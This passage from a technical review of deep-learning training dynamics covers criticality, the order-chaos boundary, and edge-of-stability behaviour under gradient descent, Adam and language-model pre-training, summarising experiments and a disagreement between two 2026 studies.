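where C depends on the starting weights, D on the network and data, η is the learning rate, μ the momentum, B the batch size, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. Doubling the learning rate therefore halved the time needed to reach the boundary. The network did not stop there. It continued into the chaotic phase, where the variance grew more slowly than a straight line. Test loss was lowest near the crossing.

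Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, affected where the network ended up relative to the boundary. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the network ended in the chaotic phase without decay, while a decay strength of 0.0005 kept it in the ordered phase. A strength of 0.00009 left it at the boundary and gave the highest test accuracy of the strengths they tried.

The evidence that training moves the network across the boundary is stronger than the evidence linking the boundary to performance. When a network overfits, test loss typically falls and then rises as the weights grow, so the minimum has to occur at some weight variance. Results from one network and dataset can't rule out that it lies near the boundary by coincidence. The agreement across learning rates, momentum values and batch sizes adds little, because within the range tested these settings mainly changed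 how fast the network moved along the same path. The theory also doesn't fully match the task, because the boundary describes what happens when the hidden layer is applied repeatedly, while the classifier applies it only once.

The variance rose steadily before the crossing, and test loss passed through a smooth minimum rather than jumping, which is useful for prediction. "Chaotic" here describes how a layer treats nearby inputs, not whether the training run is erratic, so a network can become chaotic at a time that someone could predict from its first few epochs.

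### Avalanches in the forward signal

Ghavasieh and colleagues regard Lyapunov exponents as only indirect evidence of criticality and apply tests from the physics of avalanches. In neuroscience, an avalanche is a burst of activity between two periods of silence. Artificial networks are rarely silent, so the researchers feed in a random signal and define an avalanche as the run of layers in which the signal stays above its starting strength. The duration D is the number of layers in the run, and the size S is the signal's excess above its starting strength, summed across those layers.

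A simple count gives the relation between the three exponents mentioned earlier. Suppose that the frequencies of sizes and durations follow S^(−τ_s) and D^(−τ_d), and that the average size grows as D^γ. The share of avalanches longer than D then falls as D^(−(τ_d − 1)), and the share larger than S falls as S^(−(τ_s − 1)). If an avalanche of duration D has a size of about D^γ, both expressions count the same avalanches, so

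γ = (τ_d − 1)/(τ_s − 1).

Nothing in this derivation requires a critical point, which bears out the objection by Sipling and colleagues.

Shape collapse is a more demanding test because it uses the whole course of an avalanche. For each duration D, one plots the average signal strength at each layer, then divides the layer number by D and the signal strength by D^(γ−1). If the avalanches have no typical scale, the rescaled curves for short and long avalanches match.

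In random tanh networks 3,000 layers deep, the curves did collapse, with a best value for γ of 1.58 ± 0.11. Extrapolated to infinite width, the other exponents were τ_s = 1.34 and τ_d = 1.53. These are close to the values for Barkhausen noise, the crackle a magnet produces as its regions flip direction. Ghavasieh and colleagues assign the networks to the same universality class.

But these exponents are also close to those of an ordinary random walk, whose excursions above its starting point have τ_s = 4/3, τ_d = 3/2 and γ = 3/2. In a network of finite width, the logarithm of a weak signal's strength roughly follows such a walk, as the distances between inputs did in the previous section. With the right weight variance, the walk has no drift. The avalanche results are therefore good evidence that the signal neither grows nor fades on average, but much weaker evidence that the units behave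 collectively.

Ghavasieh and colleagues also tested three sizes of ResNet, a family of convolutional networks with skip connections. The power laws were less clean, and the exponents gave γ ≈ 2, which corresponds to a different class of transition. In another test, they varied the scale factor in batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's values across a batch and then multiplies them by that factor. Activity changed sharply near a factor of 1, the usual starting value, so the design itself starts the network near the transition, as with LayerNorm in the previous section.

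These ResNets were untrained, as were all the networks in the avalanche tests. Ghavasieh and colleagues write that the results show ResNets operating near a critical point and confirm Vock and Meisel's findings, but the two sets of results concern different stages. Training adjusts batch normalization to the data, and Ghavasieh and colleagues don't expect trained networks to stay near criticality. Their training runs tested only which initial settings allow a network to learn. As the bias variance changed, the weight variance at which networks began to learn tracked the weight variance at which the signal was most sensitive to the weights, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two image datasets.

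### Heavy tails in trained networks

Some researchers look for signs of criticality in the trained weights or in the correlations between neurons. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* examines both in three-layer networks trained on handwritten digits. Two neurons count as linked if their activities are correlated strongly enough. At the end of training, the number of links per neuron and the weights both followed a power law over a limited range, so very large values were much more common than under a bell curve. Runs that failed to converge lacked these heavy tails. The paper calls the final state of the runs that converged "quasi-critical".

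Part of the paper's argument depends on the label "critical", which it applies to any connection whose two neurons have a correlation of at least 0.5. It then proposes that critical neurons bring about learning, which is close to circular. In the experiments, the loss in converged networks was flatter along the directions of the "critical" weights than along the others, which the definition doesn't guarantee. But the finding would be the same if the label were "strongly correlated", and it doesn't place the network near any boundary.

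Heavy tails could still matter if they let trained classifiers stay near the boundary without precise tuning. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) found that heavier-tailed connections kept recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, at the edge of chaos over a wider range of weight scales. *Robust Near-Critical Dynamics in Heavy-Tailed Neural Networks* (2026) derives a similar robustness for large random networks. Neither result establishes that the effect carries over to trained classifiers.

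Another approach uses a layer's weight spectrum, the eigenvalues of its weight matrix multiplied by its own transpose. For random weights these fill a band with sharp edges, while in trained layers they often have a tail that follows a power law with exponent −α. According to *Distributed Specialization* (2025), in the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization such tails result from self-organization towards a regime between order and chaos, and researchers often read an α below 2 as a sign of specialized function. By contrast, *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) puts the practical optimum at about 2 and treats lower values as a sign of overfitting.

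*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) raises the more basic objection that such measures can change when the network's function does not. Suppose a unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the spectra of both layers but none of the network's outputs. The Lyapunov exponent avoids this problem because it depends on the function from input to output.

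Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, give an account of the spectrum that doesn't rely on power laws. Training adds a signal from the data to the initial random weights. At first the signal is hidden in the random band, but once it is strong enough, a single eigenvalue separates from the band and its eigenvector begins to align with the signal. In a linear network that learns one pattern with learning rate η, this happens after

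t_c = −ln(1 + r^(1/4) s)/ln(1 − η)

steps, where s² is the initial weight variance and r is the ratio of outputs to inputs. With r = 0.5 and s = 1, the eigenvalue separates after about 61 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and after about 6 at 0.1. This is a real transition during training, and in the simple model its timing is fully predictable. It concerns whether the weights carry a detectable signal, however, and Park and colleagues leave its relation to the edge of chaos for future work.

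They also found a power-law eigenvalue spectrum, but in the regime where the learning rate was too large for useful learning. A heavy tail alone therefore doesn't show that training went well. This result doesn't directly contradict the heavy-tailed weights in converged digit networks, because individual weights and eigenvalues are different quantities.

### Pull, drift or selection

One explanation for trained networks near the boundary is self-organized criticality, in which a system's own dynamics bring it to a critical point and keep it there without outside tuning. In the standard example, a sandpile, slowly added grains steepen the slope and avalanches flatten it, so the slope stays close to the point where avalanches of every size occur.

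For networks to self-organize to the boundary, training would have to pull them towards it from both sides, and the experiments don't show this. The digit networks of Vock and Meisel stayed on the chaotic side until a penalty moved them. The clothing classifier crossed the boundary, and only a well-chosen weight decay held it there. *Power Law Graph Attention* (Gokden, 2026) discusses a language model with a modified attention mechanism that generalized only when training ran in a "critical-like" regime. Reaching that regime depended on the maximum learning rate and on the number of warm-up steps, over which the learning rate rises to its maximum. The regime isn't self-organized in the sandpile's sense, because an engineer has to find it by adjusting these two settings, and Gokden now presents the idea as a hypothesis, "not an established result".

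A single training run is better described as drifting past the order-chaos boundary. Zhang and colleagues observed this drift directly, and the rising exponent over 2,000 successive tasks is consistent with it. But the autoencoders moved the other way when each trained on the output of the one before, so the drift is not universal. The direct evidence also comes from small networks.

Selection by designers is a simple explanation for why better and newer classifiers have exponents closer to zero, which drift doesn't explain. Engineers keep the architectures and training recipes that score well, and many of their standard tools, such as normalization, skip connections and weight decay, also limit how much a network amplifies small changes. They could have done this without aiming for the boundary or knowing about it. If this explanation is right, the 80 models show which designs scored well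 enough to be kept over a decade, but are little evidence of where gradient descent would take a network designed differently.

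## Gradient descent at the edge of stability

The evidence shows training pulling networks towards the edge of stability from both sides, but it does not show this for the order-chaos boundary. The clearest cases are small networks trained with full-batch gradient descent. This method uses the whole training set at every step, so there is no sampling noise and any unevenness in the loss comes from the optimizer itself.

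### Sharpness rises to 2/η and stays there

On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The limit of stability is a curvature of 2/η, where this multiplier reaches −1. If the curvature is 100, a learning rate of 0.019 gives a multiplier of −0.9, and the displacement shrinks to 0.5% of its original size after 50 steps. A learning rate of 0.021 gives a multiplier of −1.1, and the displacement grows to 117 times its original size in the same number of steps. In a network with many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian has its own multiplier, and the direction with the highest curvature becomes unstable first.

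Textbooks therefore recommend a learning rate η small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η, which guarantees that the loss falls at every step. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that networks usually train differently. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units each and learned to classify 5,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. At a very low learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose almost throughout training but never reached the limit of 600. The researchers call this rise progressive sharpening.

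At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through the run. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, a little further each time, as they would on a quadratic. About 215 steps later, the oscillation was large enough to make the loss spike. On a quadratic, the run would have diverged, but here the loss soon began to fall again, though unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of training.

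Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern across many architectures, tasks and learning rates. When they added momentum, which changes the stability limit, the sharpness settled at the new limit. In another test, they trained a network at a learning rate of 2/200 for 6,000 steps and then cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at 300, so the learning rate had been holding it at 200 even though the network could still reach sharper regions.

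Gradient descent can avoid the edge if the learning rate is small enough, but training is then slow. In a convolutional network called VGG, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps were small enough to approximate continuous motion, so avoiding the edge throughout training would require a learning rate below 0.0009. Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With the cross-entropy loss, which is standard for classification, it usually drops at the end of training as the network's predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1.

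### How the oscillation limits itself

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explain in *Self-Stabilization* why the oscillation doesn't keep growing. A displacement x along the direction of highest curvature raises the loss by about ½Sx², where S is the sharpness. S also depends on the other weights, so while x is large, gradient descent can reduce the loss by moving those weights to where S is lower. This effect comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out.

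If y is the sharpness minus 2/η, a simplified version of the process is

x′ = −(1 + ηy)x

y′ = y + η(α − βx²/2),

where x′ and y′ are the values after one step. The number α measures how fast ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. The displacement changes sign at every step and grows whenever the sharpness is above 2/η. The sharpness falls whenever x² is above 2α/β.

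The table shows steps of this map with η = 0.01, α = 200 and β = 400. The limit is then 200, ordinary training adds 2 to the sharpness at each step, and the sharpness falls when x is above 1 or below −1.

| Step | Displacement x | Sharpness | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 200.0 | sharpness reaches the limit |
| 1 | −0.50 | 201.5 | |
| 2 | +0.51 | 203.0 | oscillation starts to grow |
| 6 | +0.62 | 208.7 | |
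| 11 | −1.04 | 212.8 | sharpness peaks |
| 15 | −1.63 | 208.1 | |
| 18 | +1.86 | 195.8 | oscillation peaks |
| 23 | −0.95 | 180.7 | sharpness at its lowest |
| 28 | +0.35 | 186.1 | |
| 36 | +0.19 | 201.0 | next cycle begins |

Each quantity responds to the other with a delay, as predator and prey populations do. Damian and colleagues show that a continuous version of the map is equivalent to a standard predator-prey model, in which the cycle repeats exactly. The numbers above make the sharpness change unusually fast so that a cycle fits into 36 steps, and this faster change makes the next cycle larger. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) gives an example with an extra cubic term, which makes the cycles die down and the sharpness settle at 2/η.

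The sandpile comparison fits better here than at the order-chaos boundary, because training raises the sharpness toward the stability threshold and the oscillation lowers it once it is above. But a sandpile has avalanches of every size, whereas α, β, the learning rate and the starting displacement determine the size of these cycles.

### Predicting the average path

The map above describes a single unstable direction. In real networks, several eigenvalues are often at 2/η at the same time, and according to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, the oscillations then interact in complex and often chaotic ways. Even with one unstable direction, the exact path is highly sensitive to the starting point. The paper therefore predicts the average path instead of each step.

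It assumes that the sharpness, once it reaches 2/η, stays there on average. Only one size of oscillation can achieve this, a mean square of σ² = 2α/β, at which the upward and downward effects cancel. In the example above σ² is 1, and the average of x² over the 36 steps is 0.99. The average path, or central flow, then follows

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where w stands for all the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness. This is ordinary descent plus a penalty on sharpness. Below the edge σ² is zero and the penalty disappears. With several unstable directions, a matrix replaces σ².

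One test trained a small vision transformer (a transformer that classifies images) with a learning rate of 0.01. Its sharpness reached the stability threshold of 200 at around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it at around step 3,600. The weights predicted by the central flow stayed close to the real ones throughout, while the prediction without the penalty drifted steadily away. The flow also predicted the mean square of the oscillation, σ², in each of three unstable directions, even though the individual swings looked erratic. It correctly predicted the smoothed loss curve, which lies above the loss on the average path by σ²/η for each unstable direction.

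The method worked across various architectures. It was less accurate at large learning rates, and errors and disruptive spikes were more common with cross-entropy loss. Within those limits, training at the edge of stability makes individual steps hard to predict, but not the long-run path. The method is not yet a practical way to forecast training, because computing the central flow requires following the network's own gradients and curvature from the start, which takes more computation than training the network.

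Berthier shows why averaging works. The central flow becomes exact in the limit where the valley is far steeper across than along. If the steepness ratio is 10,000, the weights cross the valley at every step, the sharpness cycles over roughly 100 steps, and the network moves along the valley over roughly 10,000 steps. The derivation is not rigorous, and it assumes that the sharpness stays at or below 2/η on the average path. Berthier notes that artificial losses can break this assumption. For example, if nothing pushes the weights across the valley, the oscillation can fade almost to zero before the sharpness reaches 2/η, and then take so long to grow back that the sharpness goes far past 2/η.

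### The edge as a critical point

In *The Map Behind the Flow*, Hofmann (2026) solves a model with a single weight x and the loss ¼(x² − 1)². The curvature at the minimum is 2, so the minimum becomes unstable at a learning rate η of 1. Just above that rate, the weight alternates between two values. At η = 1.1, the values are 0.81, where the curvature is 0.99, and 1.12, where it is 2.74. The stability threshold, 2/η = 1.82, lies between these two curvatures.

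This transition is continuous because the size of the alternation (the order parameter) grows from zero without a jump as the learning rate (the control parameter) increases. It is also a period-doubling. At a learning rate of about 1.24, a four-step cycle replaces the two-step one, and further doublings lead to chaos from about 1.30, which in this model is well past the edge of stability.

In Hofmann's model, the experimenter raises the learning rate past the limit set by a fixed curvature. In the full-batch experiments, the learning rate is fixed and the sharpness rises to the limit during training, so a full explanation also has to cover why it rises.

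### Why networks arrive at the edge

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, offers an argument that applies to any smooth loss with a lower bound. A step of length d lowers the loss by exactly (d²/2)(2/η − r), where r is an average of the curvature along the step. Adding up all the steps in a run gives

average r = 2/η − 2 × (total fall in loss)/(sum of d²),

where longer steps count for more in the average. The total fall in loss is limited, because the loss can't go below its minimum. If the network keeps moving, the sum of d² keeps growing and the average curvature has to approach 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a total fall of 1, for example, the average is 100 when the sum is 0.02 and 198 when the sum is 1.

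The formula is exact, but the conclusion depends on the sum continuing to grow. A run with a small learning rate can settle into a minimum before the sum gets large, and its average curvature then stays well below the limit. Litman's result shows that gradient descent can't keep taking substantial steps forever without being at the edge, but not that the sharpness must rise in every run.

Whether the sharpness rises depends on the network, the data and how far training goes. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers and a wide range of learning rates, for 200,000 steps each. The optimizers combined past gradients differently, which affects the size of their steps. After adjusting the learning rates for this effect, Lee and Lee found that the sharpness followed nearly the same curve under every optimizer until it approached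 that optimizer's edge. The shape of the curve differed between architectures.

At the lowest learning rates, the sharpness ended below its initial value. At higher rates it rose, and at the highest it followed the edge of stability. The low-rate runs probably trained in the same way as the faster ones, but may have ended during an initial dip in sharpness that the faster runs also went through. When plotted against learning rate times steps, they overlapped with the early part of the faster runs.

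*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) connects the dip and later rise in sharpness to the size of the weights. In a shallow network, the sharpness is close to the sum of two numbers, each measuring how strongly one layer's weights can amplify a signal. The weights shrink while the outputs align with the correct labels, and then grow. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) links sharpening to feature learning, the process by which hidden units change what they respond to. This is consistent with the weaker sharpening in very wide networks, whose hidden units can change very little.

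*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that progressive sharpening provably occurs in deep linear networks but still lacks a quantitative explanation in realistic networks. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that the sharpness of a small nonlinear network rises at every step until it passes 2/η, but only for particular starting weights and learning rates.

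Changing the training task can also break the pattern. In adversarial training, the network learns from inputs altered to fool it. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports that the sharpness in this setting rises at first, then oscillates with a downward trend.

### Adam has its own edge

Most practitioners use Adam, an optimizer that changes gradient descent in two ways. It follows a moving average of past gradients, keeping a fraction β₁ of the old average at each step, and it divides each weight's update by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient. Adam's stability depends on the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after the same division. The limit is

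(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

or 38/η at the common setting β₁ = 0.9. The extra factor of 19 comes from the moving average. When the gradient changes sign at every step, the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, leaving an average only 1/19 the size of the gradient. The optimizer can therefore tolerate 19 times as much curvature.

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch Adam at a range of learning rates η. The preconditioned sharpness rose to about 38/η and stayed there, although at extremely small learning rates it sometimes levelled off earlier. The ordinary sharpness usually kept rising. As the weights oscillate, the gradients in steep directions grow, so Adam takes shorter steps in those directions. This lets Adam enter sharp regions where plain gradient descent would be unstable. Ordinary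 sharpness therefore doesn't show how close an Adam run is to instability.

In *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, Fong and Yang (2026) proved that, on simple quadratic losses, this adjustment tends to push Adam back towards its edge from both sides. Plain gradient descent can't do this on a quadratic, where the curvature never changes. They also found that the preconditioned sharpness can stay well above the limit while the curvature along the rescaled gradient stays close to it, since the direction of highest curvature matters less if the gradient barely points that way.

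Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, measured how far different optimizers were from their predicted limits in full-batch training. For plain gradient descent, the typical sharpness was between 0.90 and 1.62 times the limit, and the ratio rose with the learning rate. For Adam the median ratio was 0.96, but for AdaGrad, an older adaptive method, the ratio reached 21. Measuring curvature along the actual update instead removed most of these differences. Thus 2/η is a good but imprecise guide to the sharpness at which gradient descent settles.

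Predicting a smooth path also extends to Adam. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) tracks the midpoint, distance and direction between successive steps. This model followed real runs much more accurately than one that ignored the oscillation.

### The edge changes which examples a network learns

In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the edge affects what a network learns. They trained a small network on 10,000 images to tell cars from trucks, with a learning rate of 0.01. When the sharpness first reached the limit of 200, they copied the network and halved the copy's learning rate, which doubled its limit to 400 and took it off the edge. They compared the copy with the original at equal values of learning rate times steps. This comparison is fair because,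 away from the edge, the learning rate mainly affects how fast the network moves along its path.

They tracked four groups of 50 training images:

- typical images of their class
- ambiguous images, which resembled both classes
- outliers, which they made by shifting images far away from the opposite class
- typical images with the wrong label.

Staying at the edge slowed learning on the typical and ambiguous images. It sped up learning on the outliers and the mislabelled images, so the network fitted the wrong labels faster.

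Two further experiments help explain the pattern. The outliers had all moved in related directions, so their gradients reinforced each other and lined up with the steepest direction of the loss. When Kwag and colleagues moved them equally far but in random directions, the alignment collapsed and the advantage largely disappeared. They then switched from squared error to cross-entropy, under which gradients vanish once the network is confident. The outliers' gradients still pointed in the steep direction but became very small, and the advantage passed to the mislabelled images, whose gradients stayed large. To have the advantage, a group therefore needs gradients that point in the steep direction and persist.

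The same link appeared in unaltered images. Before training reached the edge of stability, an image's distance from its class average was almost unrelated to how well its gradient lined up with the steepest direction (rank correlation −0.11). At the edge, the correlation was 0.39.

This is good evidence that the edge affects the order of learning, since the two copies were identical until the split. The size of its effect on the finished model is less clear. When the researchers split the runs well after the sharpness had levelled off, the two copies ended up similar. The effect also weakened as the number of classes grew. In one comparison, the network that stayed at the edge resisted deliberately misleading changes to ambiguous test images better when ambiguous images dominated the steepest direction during training, but worse when outliers did. Those robustness results come from a single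 random seed.

### Loss spikes and lasting changes

A loss spike at the edge of stability is usually temporary. In the table of the two-variable map, the extra loss from the oscillation grows more than 13-fold between steps 0 and 18 but is below its starting value by step 36. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, a network's output on one example also fluctuated erratically during training but changed smoothly along the central flow. A test on a single checkpoint could therefore detect a change that disappears a few steps later.

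To check whether new behaviour is only oscillation, one can average the weights over a few successive steps, which cancels most of the oscillation, or lower the learning rate, which lets it die out. If the new behaviour remains, the underlying path has changed. Very large spikes are harder to dismiss because they can make the central flow's predictions inaccurate, so the network may not return to the path it was on.

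Sharpness can help predict the first loss spike. In the 2021 experiment with a learning rate of 0.01, it crossed the limit about 215 steps before the loss jumped. Sharpness is much less useful for predicting when a new ability will appear, because a network can spend most of its training at the edge, both before and after the ability emerges.

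## Whether language-model pre-training runs at the edge of stability

Pre-training is the long stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It differs from the full-batch experiments in two ways that affect stability. Each gradient is noisy because it comes from a new batch of text, and the learning rate rises during a short warm-up and usually falls towards the end of the run. In 2026, two groups tested whether pre-training also runs at the edge of stability. They agree about large batches and the effect of lowering the learning rate, but disagree about small batches.

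### Noise moves the limit

Every batch has its own loss and therefore its own curvature, so the multiplier 1 − ηλ varies from step to step. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequences with a single weight and a learning rate of 1. At each step, the curvature is 1 or 3 with equal probability, so the weight is multiplied by 0 or −2. After ten steps, the weight has grown 1,024-fold with probability 1/1,024 and is otherwise exactly zero. The average squared weight doubles at every step, even though almost every run settles at zero.

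This process is unstable in the mean-square sense, which concerns the average squared displacement, but stable in the Lyapunov sense, which concerns the average logarithm of the displacement and so describes a typical run. The two order-chaos boundaries of narrow networks differed for the same reason, since one described average behaviour and the other typical behaviour.

The example also shows how the limit depends on batch size. If the curvature has mean λ and varies between batches with variance v, the average squared multiplier is (1 − ηλ)² + η²v. This is below 1 when

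η < 2λ/(λ² + v).

Here λ is 2 and v is 1, so the mean-square limit on the learning rate is 0.8, while full-batch gradient descent is stable up to 2/λ = 1. A typical run stays stable up to 1.33, above the full-batch limit. Averaging over four examples divides v by four and raises the mean-square limit to 0.94.

When batches are large, v is small and the limit is close to 2/λ. Meterez and colleagues call this the deterministic edge of stability. When batches are small, v dominates and is inversely proportional to the batch size B, so the limit applies to the ratio η/B. This is the stochastic edge of stability, where halving the batch size affects stability as much as doubling the learning rate.

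Gradient noise also lowers the level at which the sharpness settles. It keeps the weights bouncing along the steepest direction even when the sharpness is below 2/η, and the bouncing pushes the sharpness down further. For stochastic gradient descent, *SGD at the Edge of Stability* derives a gap below 2/η of about ηβσ²/(4α), where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in that direction, and α and β are defined as in the two-variable map of the previous section. With the values used there and a noise variance of 1,000, the sharpness settles near 195 instead of 200. Halving the batch size doubles the variance and therefore the gap. The formula agreed with measurements on small image classifiers.

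With Adam, the gap can be much larger. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the sharpness of an image classifier trained with batches of 1,000 settled at 16–27% of Adam's full-batch limit of 38/η. It was still inversely proportional to the learning rate, as one would expect at an edge. Comparing the sharpness with the full-batch limit therefore can't show whether a pre-training run is at its edge, and both groups tested stability directly.

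### A simulation at three thousand checkpoints

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At a checkpoint, they replaced each batch's loss with its quadratic approximation and fixed the factors by which Adam rescales each parameter's update. They then ran the optimizer on this problem for 25 or 50 steps, using the same sequence of batches at various multiples of the real learning rate, usually from 0.6 to 1.4.

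The critical factor is the smallest multiple of the real learning rate at which the simulated weights moved a distance of more than 100,000. Cai and colleagues count a checkpoint as at the edge of stability if this factor is between 0.9 and 1.1. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times.

They applied the test to over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs and found training at the edge of stability in models of every size. In one comparison, they trained three model sizes at eight peak learning rates. At the three lowest rates, 54 of the 90 checkpoints met the criterion, and many others narrowly missed it. For the largest model, 29 of 30 checkpoints had a critical factor between 0.9 and 1.2.

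At the three highest learning rates, only 12 of 90 checkpoints were at the edge, because most of these runs were beyond it. At the highest rate, the estimated limit was on average about a tenth of the learning rate. The quadratic approximation diverged there, but the real networks kept training and ended with a higher loss.

Training at the best learning rate sometimes went past the edge of stability. For the 787-million-parameter model, the best peak rate was 0.0025. At that rate and the four higher ones, 44 of 50 checkpoints were past the estimated limit, including at least four of the ten at 0.0025. The simulation therefore tests how the quadratic approximation behaves, but it doesn't show which learning rate will work best.

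### Directions that curve downwards

Cai and colleagues also had to deal with negative curvature before they could run this test. The Hessian of a language model's loss has some negative eigenvalues, so the loss curves downwards in some directions. In those directions the multiplier 1 − ηλ is above 1 at every positive learning rate, so gradient descent on the quadratic approximation eventually diverges.

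The negative curvature was usually small, less than a tenth of the largest positive curvature after warm-up. But for plain gradient descent at the edge of stability, even a ratio of one tenth would multiply a displacement by 1.2 at each step, enlarging it about 9,100-fold in 50 steps. The real runs remained stable, so parts of the loss that the quadratic approximation leaves out must stop this growth. Cai and colleagues call the combination of small negative curvature and stable training the "edge of convexity".

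To isolate the effect of the learning rate, they added a penalty that raised the curvature in every direction by just enough to cancel the most negative value. At a checkpoint where they tried the simulation both with and without the penalty, a sharp change appeared near the real learning rate only with the penalty.

The edge of convexity isn't a critical point of the learning rate, since lowering the rate only slows the growth. It also complicates the search for warning signs. Curvature that falls to zero can precede a sudden change, but these networks had directions with negative curvature for most of training, so negative curvature alone isn't enough to identify a particular event.

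Studies disagree about the size of the negative curvature. Meterez and colleagues also measured it after Adam's rescaling. With batches of 64, the most negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones, and with batches of 1,024 they were much larger. They trace these extremes to one type of layer and suspect that the cause is neurons that almost never activate, because Adam greatly enlarges updates to weights whose recent gradients were near zero. Cai and colleagues removed text containing rare tokens from their test data to avoid a similar distortion, and this filtering may explain part of the difference.

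### Lower learning rates lead away from the edge

When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate in their full-batch experiment, the sharpness climbed to the new, higher limit. Cai and colleagues found that this doesn't always happen in pre-training.

They cut the learning rate abruptly in six runs of their smallest model. With a peak rate of 0.002, none of the checkpoints after the cut were at the edge, whether the cut was to 60%, 45% or 30% of the old rate. After the cut to 60%, the median critical factor was 1.3. The factor would have been 1.67 if the curvature had stayed the same, so the curvature had probably risen part of the way toward the edge. After the cut to 30%, no tested multiple of the learning rate caused a blow-up at 35 of the 41 checkpoints.

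The peak learning rate also mattered. After a cut to 70%, the run with a peak of 0.008 was back at the edge at 26 of 36 later checkpoints, while the run with a peak of 0.0005 never returned. Longer training might have brought the second run back, but practical runs often end soon after the learning rate falls.

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, measured curvature directly as small language models trained. The preconditioned sharpness fell during warm-up, stayed at Adam's stability limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose again when the learning rate fell.

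They also developed critical sharpness, a measure for large models that takes less compute. It is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next step would increase the loss. Finding that rate takes five or six trial evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives. In OLMo-2 7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters, critical sharpness fell quickly early in training, then rose through the rest of pre-training and a shorter later stage. The learning rate was falling for almost all of that rise. The rise could mean that the model stayed at the edge, or that it had dropped below the edge and was sharpening again.

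### The disagreement about small batches

In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, training stayed near the edge of stability only when batches were large enough. With 512 or 1,024 sequences of text per batch, the critical factor stayed near 1 for most of training. With 256, it was near 1 only at the first checkpoints, and later no multiple in the tested range made training blow up.

They repeated the experiment on five text datasets and compared this threshold with the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches are no longer worthwhile. They estimated the critical batch size as the largest batch with a final loss within 0.3% of the best. Datasets with a higher threshold also had a higher critical batch size, with a correlation of 0.95. This correlation is strong but comes from only five datasets, and the threshold was above the critical batch size for three of them and below it for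 two.

Meterez and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens, using batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences and the best learning rate for each. At three checkpoints in each run, they simulated training on a quadratic approximation of the loss that leaves out negative curvature. In these simulations, they multiplied the learning rate and batch size by factors from ¼ to 4 in every combination, except that a batch of 1 can't shrink. They ran each combination with ten random orderings of the data.

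Varying the learning rate and batch size shows which edge a run is close to. With batches of 1 and 64, halving the batch size had about the same effect as doubling the learning rate, as at the stochastic edge. With batches of 1,024, the learning rate had a cutoff that hardly depended on batch size, as at the deterministic edge. Halving the learning rate always made the simulation stable. Meterez and colleagues conclude that most training happens within a factor of two of an edge, whatever the batch size.

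Meterez and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of the simulations. They were replying to an earlier version of the study by Cai and colleagues, but the later version also uses at most 50 steps, or about 13 million tokens with 256 sequences per batch. The simulations of Meterez and colleagues ran for up to 300 million tokens, or about 4,600 steps with batches of 64. The shorter test can miss a slow instability, because a displacement that grows by 1% a step increases only 1.6-fold in 50 steps, but about 10²⁰-fold in 4,600. To grow 100,000-fold in 50 steps, it would have to increase by 26% at every step.

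Cai and colleagues define the edge by mean-square stability, but they run a single simulation at each learning rate, which can also miss a rare divergence. In the example with multipliers 0 and −2, a single simulation would almost certainly settle at zero, although the process is unstable by their definition.

The two groups also use different standards of closeness. Cai and colleagues would count a run with a critical factor of 1.5 as away from the edge, while Meterez and colleagues would count it as within a factor of two. The short test stops at 1.4 times the real learning rate, so a run that doesn't blow up could still have an edge slightly higher up.

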